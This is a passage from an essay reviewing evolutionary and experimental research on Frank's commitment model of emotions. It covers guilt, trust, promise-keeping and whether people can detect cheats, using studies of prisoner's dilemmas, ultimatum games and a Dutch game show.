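Defenders of group selection can point to shared culture, which is peculiar to humans. It makes the members of a group behave more alike than their genes would, so whole groups can succeed or fail because of their norms. A norm of refusing unfair offers might help a group by moving resources to those who need them most. Akdeniz and van Veelen answer with the example of a mafia boss who destroys businesses that don't pay enough protection money. He too is refusing an offer he considers too low, but he makes the group poorer and less equal. His readiness to do this benefits him personally, as their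 theory would predict. They still allow that group selection may have played some part.

On balance, the comparison with other primates supports the claim that humans face unusually many commitment problems. It is weaker evidence that emotions evolved to solve them, since human language and culture are also unusual and help with many of the same problems.

### Guilt and the cost of an apology

O'Connor doubts that guilt evolved mainly as a sign for others to read. Anger and fear have typical facial expressions and postures, but guilt does not, so people can't identify a guilty person by looking. This is a serious problem for Frank's account of guilt in particular. A blush may reveal a lie, but it's less clear what sign at the roadside would show that a stranded driver would feel guilty later.

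She proposes instead that guilt helps people repair relationships. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two people who answer cheating with cheating can get stuck in a cycle of retaliation after a single mistake. An apology can end the cycle, but it has to lower the apologizer's payoff or be hard to fake. Otherwise, a cheat can apologize and cheat again every time.

O'Connor illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual cheating, and 3 for the cheat and 0 for the victim when only one person cheats. Suppose ten rounds remain. Someone who means to cooperate gains 10 by winning back a partner, because they earn 2 instead of 1 in each round. Someone who means to cheat again at once gains only 2, by earning 3 instead of 1 in a single round. An apology that lowers the apologizer's payoff by 5 is therefore worth making only for the sincere person.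 Guilt could motivate people to bear this loss, which would explain why guilty people make amends, accept punishment and even punish themselves.

The drawback is that sincere people have to make the sacrifice too, which makes it harder for guilt to evolve. In later models, O'Connor and Sarita Rosenstock found that a much smaller sacrifice is enough if expressions of guilt are even slightly trustworthy. Signs of emotion still help, but they don't have to separate honest people from mimics on their own. This does little for the stranded driver, because an apology is useful only to people who will deal with each other again.

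### Monitoring and stated principles

In Frank's model, people bear a scrutiny cost to learn someone's character before a single deal. In longer relationships, they can check conduct instead, which is also costly. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as a reduction in this checking. In its model, a trusting player watches a partner closely for the first few rounds and, if the partner cooperates, checks only occasionally after that. This player faces several others, including a mimic who cooperates until the checks become rare and then cheats.

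In one of their main cases, the trusting player watches closely for three rounds and then checks one round in four. A game lasts 50 rounds on average. The mimic gets away with about four rounds of cheating before a check ends the cooperation. If each player gets 1 per round from mutual cooperation and at most 2 from cheating a cooperator, and each check subtracts 0.25 from the checker's payoff, the mimic earns at most about 10 from a trusting partner. Two trusting players earn about 46 each.

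Perret and colleagues found that trusting players remained common even with these mimics around, and did best in the prisoner's dilemma when checking moderately reduced a player's payoff. When checking reduced the payoff a lot, players who always cheated became the most common. Trust also helped when players sometimes cheated by accident, because a player who isn't checking doesn't notice the mistake and doesn't retaliate. These results depend on the relationship lasting long enough for the mimic to lose more than it gains by cheating.

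People can also commit themselves by stating principles. In *A commitment account of norm externalisation*, Khan considers norms that people experience as objective and binding on everyone. In Khan's example, Sandy tells Betty that it was terrible of Danny to leave his infant home alone. Since such a norm applies to everyone, Betty now expects Sandy to follow it too. If Sandy later leaves her own infant alone, Betty will think her a hypocrite as well as a bad parent, and may avoid her in future. Sandy's remark commits her because it gives her more to lose by breaking the norm.

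Khan relies mainly on reputation here because it is easy to lie about one's principles. Statements of principle can stay believable on the whole, even though some people lie, if others catch and shun the liars often enough. In large societies, news of a broken commitment is less likely to reach the people who matter, and Khan thinks that guilt and shame then have to play a larger part in making people keep their commitments. A driver who declares in the desert that breaking promises is wrong is in this position, since the only person who will know whether he lived up to it is a stranger he need never see again.

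## What experiments show about keeping promises and judging who will keep them

If Frank is right, people should keep promises and carry out threats even when this costs them money and nobody can make them do it. Strangers should also be able to predict better than chance who will do so. Experiments give fairly good support to the idea that people feel bound in this way, but the evidence that strangers can tell who will follow through is much weaker.

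### Whether people act as if bound

In trust games, second players often send money back, although they would earn more by keeping it all. In 2004, the economist James Cox tested whether ordinary generosity, unrelated to having been trusted, could explain this. In one version of his game, the first player could send up to $10, which the experimenter tripled, and the second player chose how much to return. In another version, second players had the same sums to divide, but the first player had made no choice. Second players gave money away in both versions, but gave significantly more when the first player had chosen to trust them, so generosity can't be the whole explanation. Because nobody had promised anything, the extra money seems better explained by Hirshleifer's gratitude than by Frank's guilt.

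Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson added promises in an experiment published the same year. One player could keep 60 Swedish kronor or invest them to produce 100. The other player then proposed how to divide the 100, and the investor could accept or refuse, as in an ultimatum game. If both cared only about money, the other player would offer very little, so the investor would keep the 60. When investors could threaten to refuse low offers, they got better offers and more of them invested. When the other player could make promises instead, even more of them invested, and the players who made promises mostly kept their word. Nothing enforced the threats or promises, so they should have made no difference among purely selfish players.

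People who keep a promise may have intended to do what they promised anyway. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, studied the final round of a Dutch television show, in which two contestants each chose to share or grab a prize with a median value of 1,683 euros. Two sharers split the prize, a grabber facing a sharer took all of it, and two grabbers got nothing. Of the contestants who promised to share without being asked, 73 percent did, compared with 28 percent of those who made no promise. When the host asked contestants outright whether they would share, all but one said yes, but only 26 percent of those who said yes did share. So the volunteered promises may have come mainly from people who had already decided to share.

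Comparing groups that can make promises with groups that can't is more informative. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan had students get to know each other and then play prisoner's dilemmas for money. Each student received a single payment that combined the results of two games with a random amount, so nobody could work out what a partner had done. Students who could make promises were about 24 percentage points less likely to cheat than students who could talk for up to half an hour but not make promises, after allowing for sex, year of study and whether they were studying economics. Over the whole experiment, economics students, who had learned to expect self-interest, cheated 60 percent of the time and other students 39 percent, but in the groups that could make promises the figures were 29 and 26 percent.

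Responders in the ultimatum game carry out costly threats in much the same way. They often refuse unfair offers, and their refusals depend partly on whether someone chose to be unfair, as we would expect if anger exists to change other people's choices. Sally Blount found in 1995 that people refuse an unfair offer less often when a computer has generated it. Armin Falk and colleagues (2003) found that people also refuse less often when the proposer's only alternative was an even more unequal split. A dislike of unequal outcomes would not explain these differences by itself. Some responders still refused when Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) changed the rules so that a refusal cost responders their own share but left the proposer's share alone.

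Responders in the ultimatum game refuse low offers partly to build a reputation for toughness. When Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) let proposers see which offers a responder had accepted in the past, responders held out for more. But they also refused low offers when no future partner would find out, which a concern for reputation doesn't easily explain.

### Predicting a partner's choice after a conversation

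In another 1993 paper, *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan asked whether people can foresee such choices. They put 99 students who had never met into groups of three. Each group talked for 30 minutes, knowing that everyone would then play a prisoner's dilemma once with each of the other two. If both players cooperated, each got $2, and if both cheated, each got $1. If only one cheated, that player got $3 and the other got nothing. The students could promise to cooperate, but they chose in private and never learned what their partners had chosen. Each student also privately predicted what each partner would do and rated their confidence in the prediction from 50 to 100 percent.

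The 198 predictions turned out as follows.

| | Partner cooperated | Partner cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to cooperate | 130 | 31 |
| Predicted to cheat | 16 | 21 |

The base rate of cooperation was 73.7 percent. Partners whom a student expected to cooperate did so 80.7 percent of the time. Partners whom a student expected to cheat did so 56.8 percent of the time, more than twice the 26.3 percent base rate of cheating.

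Overall, 76 percent of the predictions were right. If the students had made the same number of predictions of each kind but assigned them at random, about 65 percent would have been right, so they beat chance by 11 percentage points. Belot and colleagues object that this is the wrong comparison, because anyone who predicted cooperation every time would have been right 74 percent of the time. This is a good objection to the overall score, but the predictions still had some value, because the students spotted 21 of the 52 cheats and always predicting cooperation would have missed them all.

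It is harder to say what the students were detecting, because they could make promises. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) point out in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* that when everyone promises to cooperate, the task becomes catching liars. When someone announces a plan to cheat, the partner needs no skill to predict it. Promises also seem to have changed what people did, so a student may have predicted correctly because the conversation produced an agreement, not because the partner had an honest face. A student who expected everyone to cooperate in a group of three that got on well could have been judging the mood of the group. These possibilities weaken the experiment as evidence that people can see a lasting disposition, though they wouldn't matter to a rescuer in the desert, who only wants to know whether the hitchhiker will pay.

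Later experiments with a similar design mostly agree with the original. Jeannette Brosig (2002) had 143 students talk in pairs for ten minutes and found that their predictions beat chance by 8 points on the same measure. The result held when she left out players who had said they would cheat. Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012) also found that predictions beat chance in a study of 158 students. Those who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to keep the promise than those who showed contempt.

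Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three more experiments, with 60, 84 and 158 students. They found no sign of accurate prediction in the smallest experiment, which had the largest conversation groups, but did find it in the other two. When they combined all six studies, the odds that someone predicted cooperation were on average 2.19 times as high for partners who went on to cooperate as for partners who went on to cheat, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. Someone who always predicted cooperation would show no accuracy on this measure, so it largely avoids the objection about base rates. The effect is modest. If people expect cooperation from 80 percent of those who will cooperate, an odds ratio of 2.19 means they also expect it from about 65 percent of those who will cheat. The results also differed a good deal across the six studies,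 so the average is a rough guide.

People may or may not be better at predicting the choices of acquaintances than those of strangers. The few acquaintances in Brosig's experiment predicted each other's choices perfectly. In the first experiment by Sparks and colleagues, acquaintances were right 70 percent of the time, slightly below what chance would give. Both groups were tiny, so these results leave open whether people can tell which of their friends would return a lost envelope full of money.

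### Conversations without promises

In a 2012 study, David DeSteno and colleagues prevented promises by keeping the game secret until pairs of strangers had finished talking, either face to face or by web chat. Each person then decided how many tokens to give the other. Those who had met in person predicted each other's choices more accurately than those who had chatted online. People who more often crossed their arms, leaned back, touched their hands and touched their faces gave away fewer tokens.

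These gestures might have accompanied some other cue to what people would do, such as tone of voice. So the researchers ran a second experiment in which a humanoid robot talked with participants and made either these four gestures or different ones. Participants expected fewer tokens from the robot when it made the four gestures. This is good evidence that the gestures alone can make people less trusting. The evidence that they reveal what a person will do comes entirely from the experiment with human pairs.

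Manson and colleagues could not reproduce that part. They recorded 105 students making small talk in groups of three for ten minutes, then surprised them with a prisoner's dilemma. Each student could keep $3 or pass it to a partner, who would receive double. The students passed the money on 66 percent of the time. They correctly guessed how their partners had treated them 109 times out of 206, when chance would have given 108. The four gestures were unrelated to both cheating and the students' guesses.

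Instead, students expected their partners to act as they themselves had. In 87 percent of cases, those who had cooperated expected cooperation and those who had cheated expected to be cheated. They had made their own choices before guessing, so some may have wanted to feel that their partner deserved the treatment they had chosen. Two other groups watched the conversations on video. Those who knew about the game beforehand guessed at chance level. Those who didn't made 228 correct guesses out of 409, compared with 210 expected by chance, a difference that was close to statistically significant. People who are busy making a good impression may have little attention left for judging anyone else.

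### Judging from the outside

Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten (2000) asked observers of a bargaining experiment, who had no choices of their own to justify, to guess whether each bargainer had high or low costs. The bargainers knew their own costs but could conceal them. The observers were right 55 percent of the time. Ockenfels and Selten thought visible facts such as the length of the negotiation could explain this without any involuntary signs.

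Belot and colleagues had 169 people, mostly students, watch episodes of the Dutch show and estimate how likely each contestant was to share, with higher pay for more accurate estimates. On average, viewers rated contestants who shared as 7 percentage points more likely to share than contestants who grabbed. If an estimate above 50 percent counts as a prediction of sharing, viewers were right only 52 percent of the time. Some of the 7-point difference probably came from plain facts about the contestants, such as their sex. Women were 19 points more likely to share than men, and viewers expected women to share more.

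The viewers could not tell true volunteered promises from false ones, but they did better when the host had asked the question. After hearing the answer, they raised their estimates by 10 points for contestants who were telling the truth and lowered them by 4 for those who were lying. Belot and colleagues suggest that lies are harder to disguise when the question is a surprise. If so, a rescuer might learn more by suddenly asking the stranded driver "Will you really pay?" than by listening to a prepared speech. But the result depends on only 35 predictions about contestants who answered truthfully.

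*The modular nature of trustworthiness detection* (Bonnefon, Hopfensitz and De Neys, 2013) reported five trust-game experiments in which participants saw photographs of strangers, without any conversation. Each stranger had either repaid trust or betrayed it, and participants were somewhat more likely to trust those who had repaid it. More intelligent participants were no better at this, and the judgement took no effort. Participants judged less accurately when the photographs included hair and clothing, yet most preferred those photographs. Accuracy in this and related studies was about 55 percent.

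In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) point out that many of these studies used the same photographs. Some used faces chosen because earlier participants had judged them most accurately, which would make people look good at the task. Jaeger and colleagues therefore took new photographs, with neutral expressions, of people who had played trust games for real money. In one experiment, 131 students decided whether to send money to 31 of these people. In another, 266 students were paid for predicting correctly who was trustworthy. Neither the decisions nor the predictions had any relation to how trustworthy the people were, whether or not the pictures showed more than the face. This is a better test than the earlier ones, but a photograph of a neutral face leaves out most of the signs on Frank's list, including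 voice, breathing and movement.

Willingness to refuse an unfair offer may be easier to see than dishonesty. Boris van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) showed people photographs that players in a simplified ultimatum game had posed for before playing. The viewers guessed better than chance which players had refused an unfair offer. This difference would make sense, because tough bargainers benefit when others know they are tough, while cheats have a reason to hide their dishonesty.

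Research on lie detection gives similarly low figures. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined results from more than 24,000 people who had judged whether others were lying. On average, they were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They correctly identified 61 percent of true statements but only 47 percent of lies. In many of these experiments, the researchers had told people to lie, so the liars had little reason to feel guilty and may have shown fewer signs of lying. The contestants on the Dutch show, however, chose to lie for large sums in front of an audience, and viewers still found most of them hard to judge.

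### Agreement, accuracy and whether honesty pays

People may agree about who looks trustworthy without being right. Rule, Krendl and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces*, note that people's impressions of faces are often very similar. Yet they found that corporate criminals looked no less trustworthy than other executives, and that the choice of photograph could change how trustworthy someone seemed. Jaeger and colleagues could make the same person look more or less trustworthy by slightly changing the shape of the face with software. Agreement may even help mimics, because they can learn from it what to imitate. But in the experiment by Manson and colleagues, observers of the same conversation agreed no more often than chance would predict.

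Judgements that are better than chance may still be too inaccurate for honest people to earn more than cheats. *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* reports some of the most accurate predictions in this literature. Students expected cooperation from 130 of the 146 partners who cooperated (89 percent) and from 31 of the 52 who cheated (60 percent). If everyone cooperated with the partners they expected to cooperate and cheated the rest, someone who always cooperated would earn an average of 0.89 × 2 = 1.78 dollars per game, while someone who always cheated would earn 0.60 × 3 + 0.40 × 1 = 2.20 dollars.

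The result changes if people can walk away from a partner they distrust, leaving both with nothing. Cheats would then earn 0.60 × 3 = 1.80, almost the same as honest people. The desert case favors honesty more, because a stranded driver who gets the ride gains only a little more by cheating than by paying. An odds ratio of 2.19 corresponds to judging about 60 percent of people correctly, if mistakes are equally likely in both directions. That is above the 53 percent at which honest people start to do better than cheats, if rescuers act on their judgement.

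But by the same reasoning as before, rescuers with 60 percent accuracy should choose drivers by how honest they look only if between about 7 and 14 percent of all drivers are honest. Cooperation was far more common in these experiments, ranging from 43 percent on the television show to 74 percent among the students who could make promises. If drivers are that honest, a rescuer should stop for everyone, and a driver who keeps the money does better than one who pays.
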